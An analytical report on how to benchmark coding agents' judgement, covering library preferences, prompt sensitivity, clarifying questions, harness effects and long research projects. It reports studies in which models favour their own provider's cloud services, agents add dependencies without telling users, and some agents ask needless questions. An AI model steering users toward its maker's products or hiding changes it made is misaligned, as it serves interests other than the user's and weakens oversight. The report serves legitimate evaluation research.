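top share = 14 ÷ 20 = 70%.

The agent picked arrow in 14 of the 20 runs, but 20 runs give only a rough estimate of how often it would do so in the long run. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the long-run rate could be less than half. Reporting only arrow's share also leaves out how the other six picks were distributed. They could all be pendulum, or six different packages, so the designer should publish the full counts.

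Combining projects can hide even more. In the made-up example below, two agents each do ten runs in each of two projects. All their other picks are pendulum.

| | Arrow in project 1 | Arrow in project 2 | Top share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Agent B | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 70% |

Agent B seems to choose differently in the two projects, while agent A doesn't, but they have the same overall top share.

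This problem also occurs in real data. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts, such as "add user authentication", in four new projects. The prompts covered 20 categories of tool and never named a specific tool. Vitest, a JavaScript tool, was the top choice for testing, with 59% of picks overall. But Vitest isn't a realistic option for Python, and in the Python project the agent picked pytest every time. The overall figure makes the agent look less consistent in its choices than it was.

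### Why an even spread is the wrong standard

An even split among the three libraries, with arrow chosen in 33% of runs instead of 70%, is a sensible target only if all three are equally suitable. If arrow fits the project slightly better, a careful agent could pick it every time, and an agent that split its picks evenly would choose a slightly worse library in two runs out of three.

Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, reject the even spread for this reason. Their June study protocol states nine hypotheses about when Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex "build" (write the code themselves) or "buy" (import an outside library). The agents will work on five projects, including a web server and a message broker, each with five stages, in both Python and JavaScript.

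Agents may have systematic preferences when they are told to reuse a library but not which one. The data will support this hypothesis if, for most decision points, one library accounts for more than 50% of choices and is the most common choice for both agents and in both languages.

The meaning of the 50% threshold depends on how many libraries are available. With two candidates, one always gets at least half the picks, while with ten, a 40% share would be a strong preference but would miss the threshold. The protocol also calls for only one session for each combination of agent, language, stage and instruction. That gives two picks per decision point in each language, so the top share within a language can only be 50% or 100%.

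Requiring the same library in both languages is harder to justify. In the protocol's example, the agent needs to parse web requests, and the candidates are h11 in Python and http-parser-js in JavaScript. An agent could choose h11 every time in Python and http-parser-js every time in JavaScript and still fail the test. Comparing the two agents within each language would be better.

Lulla and colleagues plan to check whether one session is enough. They will first run every stage of one project five times with each agent and language, for a total of 100 sessions. Unless all five runs agree in at least 80% of the combinations, they will use three runs per combination in the main study. However, this check covers only the decision to build or buy, so an agent that imported a different library each time would appear completely stable.

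Under the protocol, using the standard library counts as building, so Python's `fromisoformat` falls in the same category as a hand-written date parser. A benchmark that includes the date bug would need to separate the two. The study's results don't appear to be out yet.

It is more useful to compare the agent's choices with those of engineers given the same prompt than with an even spread. If the agent installs arrow in 14 of 20 runs, that is unremarkable when 12 of 20 engineers do the same, but it needs an explanation when only three do. One engineer asked 20 times would probably give the same answer each time, so consistency alone isn't a fault. But an agent makes choices in many people's projects, so a group of engineers is a better comparison than one engineer.

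### Changing details that shouldn't matter

The designer can next change a detail that is irrelevant to the choice and see whether the agent's picks change. To interpret the result, the designer needs to know how much the picks vary when nothing changes. When Ong and Vikati ran each prompt three times with the same model and project, all three picks agreed in 73% of cases. They also worded each question in five ways, and the top tool was the same for 76% of wordings on average. Some of the apparent effect of wording must therefore be ordinary variation between runs. To isolate the effect of wording, the designer should check whether picks differ more between wordings than between repeats of one wording.

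The order of the options is another irrelevant detail that can affect a model's choice. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of Python solutions that differed in one quality, such as the number of comments. Each model chose between descriptions of the two options, then between the solutions in code. Qwen3-8B, a small model, made matching choices 90% of the time in the basic test. But it was choosing by position, so when the researchers swapped the order, it almost never chose the same solution again.

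Existing code is often a good reason for an agent to change its choice. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,625 trials with four agents and six pairs of equally functional implementations, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. When the project had no relevant examples, all four agents preferred the same option in each pair. When all the existing code used the other option, the agents used that option in 359 of 360 trials. This was the right response because the prompt told them to follow the project's conventions.

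Agents' sensitivity to the location of examples is harder to defend. The agent adopted the style of three examples in 96% of trials when they were in files for the resource it was extending, but in only 4% when they were in files for a similar resource. The closest code may well be the best guide, but adoption could change from 0% to 100% depending on which of the closest files contained the same number of examples. A task designer who puts one example in the repository may therefore decide the result without meaning to. Preferences measured in an empty project may also disappear in an established one.

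Some details that seem irrelevant can matter to the choice. Amplifying, which published Ong and Vikati's survey, says that asking the same questions about tools in English and Chinese led to different choices. That could be a flaw, but a developer who writes in Chinese may be more likely to need services that work in China. The designer should therefore ask engineers beforehand whether changing each detail ought to affect the choice.

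### Checking the agent's reasons

An agent's explanation can help show whether it considered the project. In one response Ong and Vikati publish, Claude Code recommends GitHub Actions partly because the project is already on GitHub. Anyone can check that fact, and it favours GitHub Actions over the alternatives. In another, Claude Code recommends the package manager pnpm because it is fast and saves disk space. Both claims may be true, but they apply to almost any JavaScript project.

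An agent can give a reason that fits the project but didn't determine its choice. The designer can test this by changing the fact the reason relies on. For example, an agent might say it picked GitHub Actions because the project is hosted on GitHub. If it still picks GitHub Actions when the project is moved to GitLab, the hosting probably didn't affect the choice much.

Models also don't always use what they recommend. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models to rank the best languages for five projects and, separately, to write each project's initial code. The top recommendation matched the most-used language in only 7 of the 40 combinations of model and project. A designer therefore can't save money by asking an agent what it would choose instead of having it do the task.

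Sometimes the agent asks a question instead of choosing. Ong and Vikati found no identifiable pick in 357 responses. In 136 of those, Claude Code had asked for more information, such as the expected workload before setting up background jobs. Responses that ask for information need their own category, since asking may be the best thing to do. Users may also have no reason to check for a new package if the agent adds it without mentioning it. Lulla and colleagues plan to measure how many of the new libraries an agent uses appear in its reply to the user.

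### Preferences for libraries and languages

Twist and colleagues also provide some of the best-known evidence that models have strong preferences. They gave the eight models 525 Python tasks from an existing benchmark, excluding tasks whose prompts named the library in the reference solution, and collected three answers per task from each model. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. They call this overuse, but a choice that differs from the reference isn't necessarily bad. The prompt also required an outside library, though other wordings produced similar preferences.

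To compare languages, the researchers used five new projects for which they considered Python a poor fit, such as a low-latency trading platform. They collected 100 responses from each model for each project. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58%), and no model used Rust. This is fairly strong evidence of a habit, but the prompt asked for "the initial code", and some engineers would write a first version in Python and replace it later.

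All eight models are now old, so their preference for established tools may be out of date. In a separate set of projects, they used Flask, a web framework from 2010, in 88% of responses for a web server and the newer FastAPI in 9%. In Ong and Vikati's survey, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, a database tool from 2019, in 79% of its picks for one JavaScript project. Claude Opus 4.6 never chose Prisma and always picked Drizzle, released in 2022. Each model received at most 15 prompts, but the project was the same, so the difference came from the models. A report on an agent's choices should therefore give the exact model version.

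Agents in established projects seem to use a much wider range of libraries than models working without a project, whose preferences Twist and Zhang (2026) describe as narrow. Their paper, *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests in four languages from the AIDev dataset. Agents imported a library in 29.5% of them and added a new dependency in only 1.3%. In total, they imported 3,988 different outside packages.

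The variety may come from the projects rather than the agents. The pull requests cover 1,832 repositories, so an agent that only imported what each project already used would produce a long list of packages. An agent that always chose the same package for each job, such as arrow for dates, would also produce a long list. To measure preference, the researchers would need to group the choices by job and count only cases where several packages were suitable. They also had no human baseline for how often developers import libraries.

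### Do models favour their own provider's products?

Many companies that make models also sell cloud services, so a preference could benefit them commercially. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, tested this with 20 kinds of job, such as storing files or translating text, that several providers' services can do. They compared ten models linked to Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba with three models that had no such link:

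provider preference = how often the model picks its own provider − how often unlinked models pick that provider.

If models with no link to Google choose Google 40% of the time and a Google model does so 55% of the time, the Google model's preference for its own company is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 40% accounts for Google's general popularity, which would make any model more likely to choose it.

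The researchers collected 15,600 single responses and 2,000 agent runs, with ten files written in each run. In single responses, six of the ten linked models showed a statistically significant preference for their own provider. All seven models tested as agents preferred their own provider, usually more strongly than in single responses. The table gives the three largest preferences, in percentage points.

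| Model | Single responses | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.8 | 39.2 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 12.2 | 30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 7.9 | 18.2 |

Listing the alternatives in the prompt didn't reliably reduce a model's preference. In agent runs, it reduced Nova Pro's preference from 51.0 points to 10.6 but increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

Early choices also tended to persist. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file, it also chose Google for 90.3% of the later, unrelated jobs. That could tie a project to one company, but an engineer might also prefer a single account and bill. Measuring how often the unlinked models stay with their first provider would help separate the two explanations.

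The results are good evidence that some models favour their own provider, but they don't show why. A company may train its model on more of its own documentation without intending to promote anything. Catal and colleagues say their findings aren't evidence of intent. The baseline is also fairly uncertain because it comes from only three unlinked models.

### Sound default or habit?

A strong preference for a popular library can be good engineering. Such a library usually has more users to find its bugs, more documentation and more developers who already know it. A maintainer may be glad that the agent chose something familiar.

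But the agent may be repeating what was common in its training data, or choosing what benefits its provider. Twist and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which models favour popular libraries, people publish the resulting code, and later models train on it. New libraries would then struggle to gain users even when they are better.

Both explanations can be true, since a library may be common in training data because engineers found it good. A preference that comes from training can also help the user if the model has learned to use that library well. In *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models write better code with some libraries than with equivalent ones. They told six models which of 170 Python libraries to use and scored 25,500 responses on qualities including correctness and readability.

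Across 188 pairs of competing libraries and six models, 11.17% of the comparisons showed a significant difference. The paper's headline difference of 84% comes from a single example with GPT-4o. The evidence suggests that large gaps exist but are uncommon, though a language model provided three of the five scores in each total.

In 86.17% of library pairs, which library scored higher depended on the model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that teams should choose the library and model together, but the figure is weak evidence for this. If chance alone decided which library scored higher, the result would differ among six models in about 97% of pairs (1 − 2 × 0.5⁶). Most of the pairs were probably close to ties. The study also doesn't show whether models prefer the libraries they use best, because the prompt always named the library.

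To help explain why an agent prefers arrow, a designer could let the agent choose a library freely in some runs and assign it each library in others. Three other tests would also help.

| Test | Result that suggests a sound default | Result that suggests habit or commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Assign each library in turn | The agent's work is better with arrow | The work is equally good with pendulum |
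| Add a requirement that only pendulum meets | The agent switches to pendulum | It still picks arrow |
| Give engineers the same prompt | Most also choose arrow, for reasons specific to the project | Few choose arrow |
| Try models from companies with no stake in the choice | They choose arrow about as often | They choose it much less often |

The second test is probably the most informative, because an agent should drop even a sound default when it doesn't suit the project. The last test is useful for detecting commercial interest but can't rule out habit, since models from different companies may learn from much the same code. The four agents that Zhu and colleagues tested came from two companies but shared all six defaults.

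None of these tests measures the loss of variety across projects. If an agent picks the arrow library in 700 of 1,000 projects, each choice may be sound, but a security flaw in arrow would affect all 700. For projects that need the same kind of library, a benchmark can report the share in which the agent picks its most frequent choice, separately from how well each choice suits its project.

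## What the scores show about judgement as supervision decreases

An agent that picks sound libraries on a benchmark may still need supervision in real work. Benchmark tasks are short, and their authors have usually decided what counts as a good answer. Before reducing supervision, people need to know whether the agent has good judgement more generally. To measure this, a benchmark can define judgement as choosing well when nobody has stated the rule, keeping to the scope of the task, and asking when the choice belongs to someone else.

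| Part of judgement | What to measure | Example from the date bug |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing well without a stated rule | How often the agent follows rules that an engineer could infer from the repository | It uses an installed parser although the prompt doesn't mention packages |
| Keeping to the task's scope | How often it makes no changes that the task didn't call for | It repairs the date function and leaves the logging code alone |
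| Asking when the choice belongs to someone else | How many such choices it raises, and how many of its questions were necessary | It asks before dropping support for Python 3.10 |

An agent can be strong in one part and weak in another. An agent that asks about every detail will rarely overstep, but it will save its user little work. Limits on which files a patch may change, like those in FrontierCode, are an easy way to measure scope, but they don't detect actions that leave no trace in the patch, such as sending data to an outside service.

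### How much the person leaves open

An agent's autonomy depends partly on how much a person specifies beforehand. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* proposes a five-level scale of specification so that researchers can test how much a change needs. The agent has the most to decide at level 0.

| Level | What the person provides | For the date bug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A one-sentence request | "Dates are broken, please fix" |
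| 1 | Normal examples | A full timestamp and the time it should produce |
| 2 | Counterexamples and non-goals | "2011-11" should raise an error, and other date code should stay as it is |
| 3 | A state machine or decision table | A table of every accepted format and its result |
| 4 | Executable contracts or formal properties | Tests that any parser must pass |

Even level 4 can leave the choice of library open, so a designer who wants to study how agents choose dependencies would need to vary the package rules separately.

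The length of a task is a poor guide to autonomy, because an agent can do days' worth of work while a person makes the most important choices. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

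### The gap between the two tracks

DepDec-Bench has two tracks, one that states the policy and one that withholds it. Singla and colleagues intend them to separate an agent's ability to follow rules from its ability to decide well without them. They report no scores on either track, so the percentages in this example are invented.

Suppose agent A scores 85% with the policy stated and 60% without it, while agent B scores 75% and 70%. Agent A suits close supervision, where a person writes down the policy and checks the result, while agent B suits work with little supervision. A team that states its policy in a share s of its tasks can expect a score of 60 + 25s from A and 70 + 5s from B. These are equal when s is one half, so A is better for a team that states its policy in more than half of its tasks.

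B's ten-point lead without the policy could be due to chance. With 100 tasks in the track, and assuming independent results, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from about −3 to 23 points.

If human engineers score 90% with the policy and 65% without it, their gap is also 25 points. A's gap is then not specific to A, and may only mean that the withheld rules are hard to guess. A would trail the engineers by five points on both tracks, which would suggest a small general weakness rather than a particular problem with unstated rules.

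B now looks odd, because it beats the engineers when the policy is missing but breaks stated rules that they follow. It may be unusually good at reading repositories, or it may have habits that happen to match the benchmark's rules. An agent that never adds a package, whatever the prompt says, would have no gap between its scores on the two tracks. The designer can check for such habits by reversing the rule in some prompts, for example by asking for a new package where the usual policy forbids one. An agent that avoids packages out of habit will still not add one.

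The table separates the rules that engineers could infer from those they couldn't, using the same invented scores on 100 tasks without the policy.

| | Correct on 60 tasks with rules most engineers inferred | Correct on 40 tasks with rules most engineers missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers | 54 | 11 | 65 |
| Agent A | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| Agent B | 40 | 30 | 70 |

B has the highest total, but A scores far better where the repository shows what the maintainer wants. B's lead comes entirely from rules that few engineers could guess, so it is weak evidence of judgement. The designer should use one group of engineers to sort the tasks and another to set the human score. If the same group does both, its lucky guesses will make the rules look easier to infer than they are.

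Singla and colleagues don't mention a human baseline in their roadmap. Adding one would be expensive, since each track would need its own group of engineers. But without it, nobody can tell whether a low score on the policy-unspecified track is due to the agent or the rules.

### Does the agent ask?

When a rule is missing, an agent sometimes does best to ask a question. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages and code. A simulated user with access to the full issue answered the agents' questions. When the prompt required agents to ask, every model solved more tasks than it did with the shortened issue alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full issues.

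Another experiment gave agents a mixture of full and shortened issues and let them decide whether to ask. An ideal agent would ask about all the shortened issues and none of the full ones.

| Model | What the prompt said about questions | Asked about a full issue | Failed to ask about a shortened issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | It may ask if anything is unclear | 0% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Check that all the information is there before proceeding | 24% | 9% |
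| Claude Sonnet 4 | Asking is critical to success | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Asking is critical to success | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Any of the three wordings | 0% | 100% |

Llama missed the fewest shortened issues under the strongest wording, but only because it asked about nearly everything. A benchmark that counted only missed questions would rank it above Sonnet 4.

These models are old, but the test has a flaw that also matters for newer ones, because it counts every question about a full issue as unnecessary. In the pylint task from OpenAI's audit, the task's tests required a particular name for the new function, so an agent would have had good reason to ask what to call it. Some of the questions in Sonnet 3.5's 24% may have been good ones too.

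The shortened issues are also vague from the start, whereas engineers often discover a gap only after reading the code. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks built around gaps of that kind, each with three to five pieces of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. The agent can ask questions through a tool, which supplies the answer if the question concerns one of these gaps. To confirm that the gaps emerge during the work, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions about database tasks without access to the database. The share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

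On the software tasks, Opus 4.6 solved 69% in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 9% when it had to ask for what was missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 85% to 5%. These drops exaggerate how badly the agents ask, because an agent must fill every gap to solve a task. An agent with an 80% chance of noticing each of four gaps would notice all four in only 41% of attempts (0.8⁴).

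The benchmark's other measure, Ask-F1, penalises both missed gaps and needless questions:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of questions that concern a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about. Suppose an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps. Four of the questions each concern a different gap, and the rest concern none. The agent's recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is about 15%.

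Opus 4.6 had an Ask-F1 score of 30% on software tasks, while GPT-5.4 scored 36%. Opus still solved more of the tasks because it found more of the gaps, though it also asked more irrelevant questions. Which agent is better depends on how bad an irrelevant question is compared with a missed gap, and Ask-F1 fixes that trade-off in advance. Trinh and colleagues also require each gap to have one clear answer that the agent can't work out itself. This makes grading reliable, but it leaves out cases where a sensible agent would make a defensible choice and mention it afterwards.

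More recent models still benefit a great deal from asking questions. *SWE-Clar* bases its 100 tasks on freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000, and lets agents ask as many questions as they want before they start coding. The table shows how often two models delivered software that passed every test.

| Model | No questions | After asking questions | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
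| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Nobody could guess many of the missing details, so the 6% score isn't a measure of bad judgement. The gap between 49% and 75% is more informative because Luna could have asked for the details it still lacked. But the instructions told agents to clarify the critical details, so the benchmark doesn't test whether they would think to ask. It also sets no fixed limit on questions, which makes it a poor test of restraint in asking them.

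*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that as agents ask more questions, their performance on software tasks often levels off or declines, while the burden on users grows. *ClarEval* (2026) penalises redundant questions for this reason, and reports that most of the eleven agents it tested lack systematic clarification skills.

*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* defines the value of asking as follows:

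value of clarification = expected loss without it − cost of asking.

Suppose an agent is about to add library B to the settings project. If the maintainer objects, undoing the change will take 60 minutes, while answering a question beforehand would take 10. With a 40% chance of an objection, asking saves 14 minutes on average (0.4 × 60 − 10). With a 10% chance, asking wastes 4 minutes on average, so the agent should add the library and mention it in its summary. These figures assume that the answer removes all risk of having to undo the change.

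With less supervision, a question causes a longer delay if the agent has to wait until morning for an answer, and a mistake does more damage if nobody will check the work. A benchmark could account for this by stating in the prompt how many minutes the agent must wait for an answer, and adding up the minutes lost to questions and mistakes. An agent with good judgement would ask fewer trivial questions as the wait grew longer, but would still ask before doing something that is hard to undo.

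### Other explanations for a low score

An agent may choose badly because it lacks information about the project. In the Django example, the designer can supply the old tickets about `distinct()` and run the task again. If the agent then makes the choice engineers make, the problem was the missing context. But if the tickets were available and the agent never opened them, its failure to look is a weakness in judgement.

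The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. In the experiment with full and shortened issues, a stronger instruction cut Sonnet 3.5's rate of missed questions from 81% to 9%. Had the experiment used only one prompt, the model would have looked either reckless or careful, depending on the wording. Designers should therefore test several wordings, as they would when describing an agent's preferences, and report the range of results.

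An agent may also do badly because it gets no chance to revise, as in METR's study. To see how much this matters, the designer can send the agent the reviewer's comments and grade the second version separately. An agent that adds a needless package and removes it when asked is suitable for supervised work, even if its first attempt failed. The second score is less useful for predicting how the agent will do unsupervised, where nobody will comment on its work.

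The software around the model, often called the agent harness, can have an even larger effect. It supplies the prompt and tools, decides what happens after an error, and controls what the model remembers. Gorinova and colleagues compare nine leaderboard entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do in a command-line terminal. The table lists five of these entries.

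| Agent software | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 79.8% ± 1.6 |
| Capy | 75.3% ± 2.4 |
| Droid | 69.9% ± 2.5 |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% ± 2.7 |
| Claude Code | 58.0% ± 2.9 |

The range is almost 22 points, nearly as large as agent A's gap between the tracks. The comparison isn't controlled, since different organisations built the software and some may have tuned it for this benchmark, but the margins of error are far too small to explain the difference. Gorinova and colleagues also cite more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs by the company AI21, in which computing resources and random seeds changed the pass rate even with the same model and software.

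Terminal-Bench measures whether agents complete tasks, so the table doesn't show how much agent software changes their judgement, though the effect could easily be as large. Software that puts the contribution guide into every prompt would raise scores on the policy-unspecified track without any change to the model. That would be a real improvement for a team using the whole system, but crediting it to the model would be a mistake. Gorinova and colleagues sensibly want leaderboards to record the versions of the model, agent software, environment and dataset, and to require at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes.

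### Evidence from longer work

Longer projects involve choices that short tasks leave out, such as when to abandon an approach. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used two research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs. The papers' original authors then graded what the agents wrote.

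The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in mainly to fix a software bug, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The logs show several poor choices. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents dropped promising ideas after small tests, often on data they had made up or picked by hand. Automated reviewers repeatedly told them the work wasn't good enough, and they responded by adding caveats instead of trying something new. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both exceeded the page limit.

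This is some of the most direct evidence about judgement, because experts examined the choices as well as the result. The sample is tiny, though, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. They had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Those biases could turn a borderline paper into a rejection, but scores of 1 and 2 are far below acceptance.

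The agent software is a more serious alternative explanation. A bug reset one agent's session 14 times and the other's five times, and each reset lost some context, which could explain some of the forgotten instructions. However, when the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw many of the same failures, including underpowered experiments and no new contribution. This agent also managed its resources badly, but in the opposite way, by spending its whole model budget in just over two days.

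This study has no human control either. The original authors worked for months, and a good researcher with only six days might also have produced a rejected paper. The agents also had to write a paper, so they couldn't get credit for concluding that they had nothing worth publishing. The study is therefore better evidence that these agents couldn't replace the authors than that they had worse judgement than a person would have under the same conditions.

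OpenAI's report covers far more work in much less detail. From January to July 2026, the company's agents succeeded more often at tasks of most lengths. But in the latest six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company used an AI classifier to identify successes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

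Interventions are a useful measure of how much supervision agents still receive, but a poor measure of judgement unless someone records the reasons for them. A researcher might step in to stop a bad experiment, supply a password or change the goal, and only the first clearly counts against the agent. A lack of interventions is also ambiguous, because the agent may have chosen well or nobody may have been watching. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, so the data provide little evidence of how they would choose research priorities.

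In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 196,212 pull requests from across a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The share that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes declined slightly.

The merge rate is less reassuring than it seems because human review declined between 2024 and 2026. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The merge rates for the two years therefore don't measure the same thing.

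Open-source projects, by contrast, began reviewing more of agents' pull requests. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share without any review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human pull requests. Comparisons of merge rates between companies or years therefore need to include review rates.

Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge. If lighter review had let through many more broken changes, the revert rate should have risen. He, Agarwal and colleagues reasonably treat the stable rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that it misses many defects and maintenance problems. It is even weaker evidence about dependency choices, since few people would revert a working date parser just because the project already had one, even though they would then have two to maintain.

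### Do good choices on short tasks predict good choices on long ones?

No study appears to test directly whether scores on short tasks predict an agent's judgement when it works with less supervision. The best reason to expect that they do is that long projects contain many short decisions. An agent that ignores installed libraries in ten-minute tasks will probably ignore them in a ten-day project too.

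Small error rates compound over many choices. If an agent makes 95% of its choices well and each choice is independent, it will make 20 good choices in a row only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Real choices aren't independent, because an agent may notice and repair an earlier mistake, or build on it and make it harder to reverse.

In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. These agents might have scored well on a short test of proposing hypotheses. They failed later, when results were disappointing and they had to decide what to do next. This suggests that short tasks can fail to measure a skill that long projects need, though two projects are too few to tell how often this happens.

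A high correlation between two measures across models doesn't show that success on one predicts success on the other in a particular case, because stronger models tend to do better at everything. In *SWE-Clar*, models that answered more questions about the requirements correctly also delivered more working software, with a correlation of 0.89 across nine models. Yet every model failed to implement some requirements it had explained correctly, and these made up 6% to 8% of all the requirements.

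A better study would test the same choice in a long project and in a short task. Suppose an agent adds a second date library 30 hours into a project. The researchers could save the project just before this and give the decision to a fresh copy of the agent as a short task. If the fresh copy reuses the installed library, the long history probably caused the mistake, and the short-task score would overstate the agent's judgement in long projects. If it also adds a second library, the short task captures the weakness. Repeating this for many decisions would show which kinds of judgement carry over from short tasks to long projects. Each decision would need several runs because agents' choices vary by chance.

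### Later outcomes or graders' opinions?

Reverts and outages don't depend on a grader's taste, but they are an imperfect test of an agent's judgement. Gorinova and colleagues describe signals such as reverts, incident reports and customer feedback as the closest to ground truth, though delayed and confounded. Several people and agents may have changed the code before it broke, and the person who assigned the work may have given one agent the riskier tasks.

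Serious outcomes are also rare. If one agent's changes cause a revert 2% of the time and another's 3%, a study would need about 3,800 randomly assigned pull requests from each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time a team had collected that many and waited for problems to appear, it might already be using newer models.

Good choices can also have bad outcomes. A package with no known flaws when the agent chose it may later turn out to have a serious vulnerability, so a review of incidents needs a reference date like DepDec-Bench's. Mistaking a careless choice for a good one is probably the more common error, since careless choices often cause no visible trouble for years.

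Graders can consider what was known at the time and notice duplicated code before it causes problems. However, they disagree with each other, and a maintainer may object to code that never causes any. Later outcomes are therefore better evidence of faults that cause visible damage, while graders can better assess maintainability soon after the work is done. Neither is a good test of whether the agent should have asked first, unless someone records which decisions it was entitled to make.

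The two kinds of evidence are more useful together. A company could assign similar tasks at random to two agents, have maintainers grade the patches without knowing which agent wrote them, and follow the code for a year, recording reverts, incidents, and the hours people spent understanding and changing it. Graders would have reason to keep a criterion against needless dependencies if patches with them took longer to maintain, and could give a naming preference less weight if breaking it added no work.
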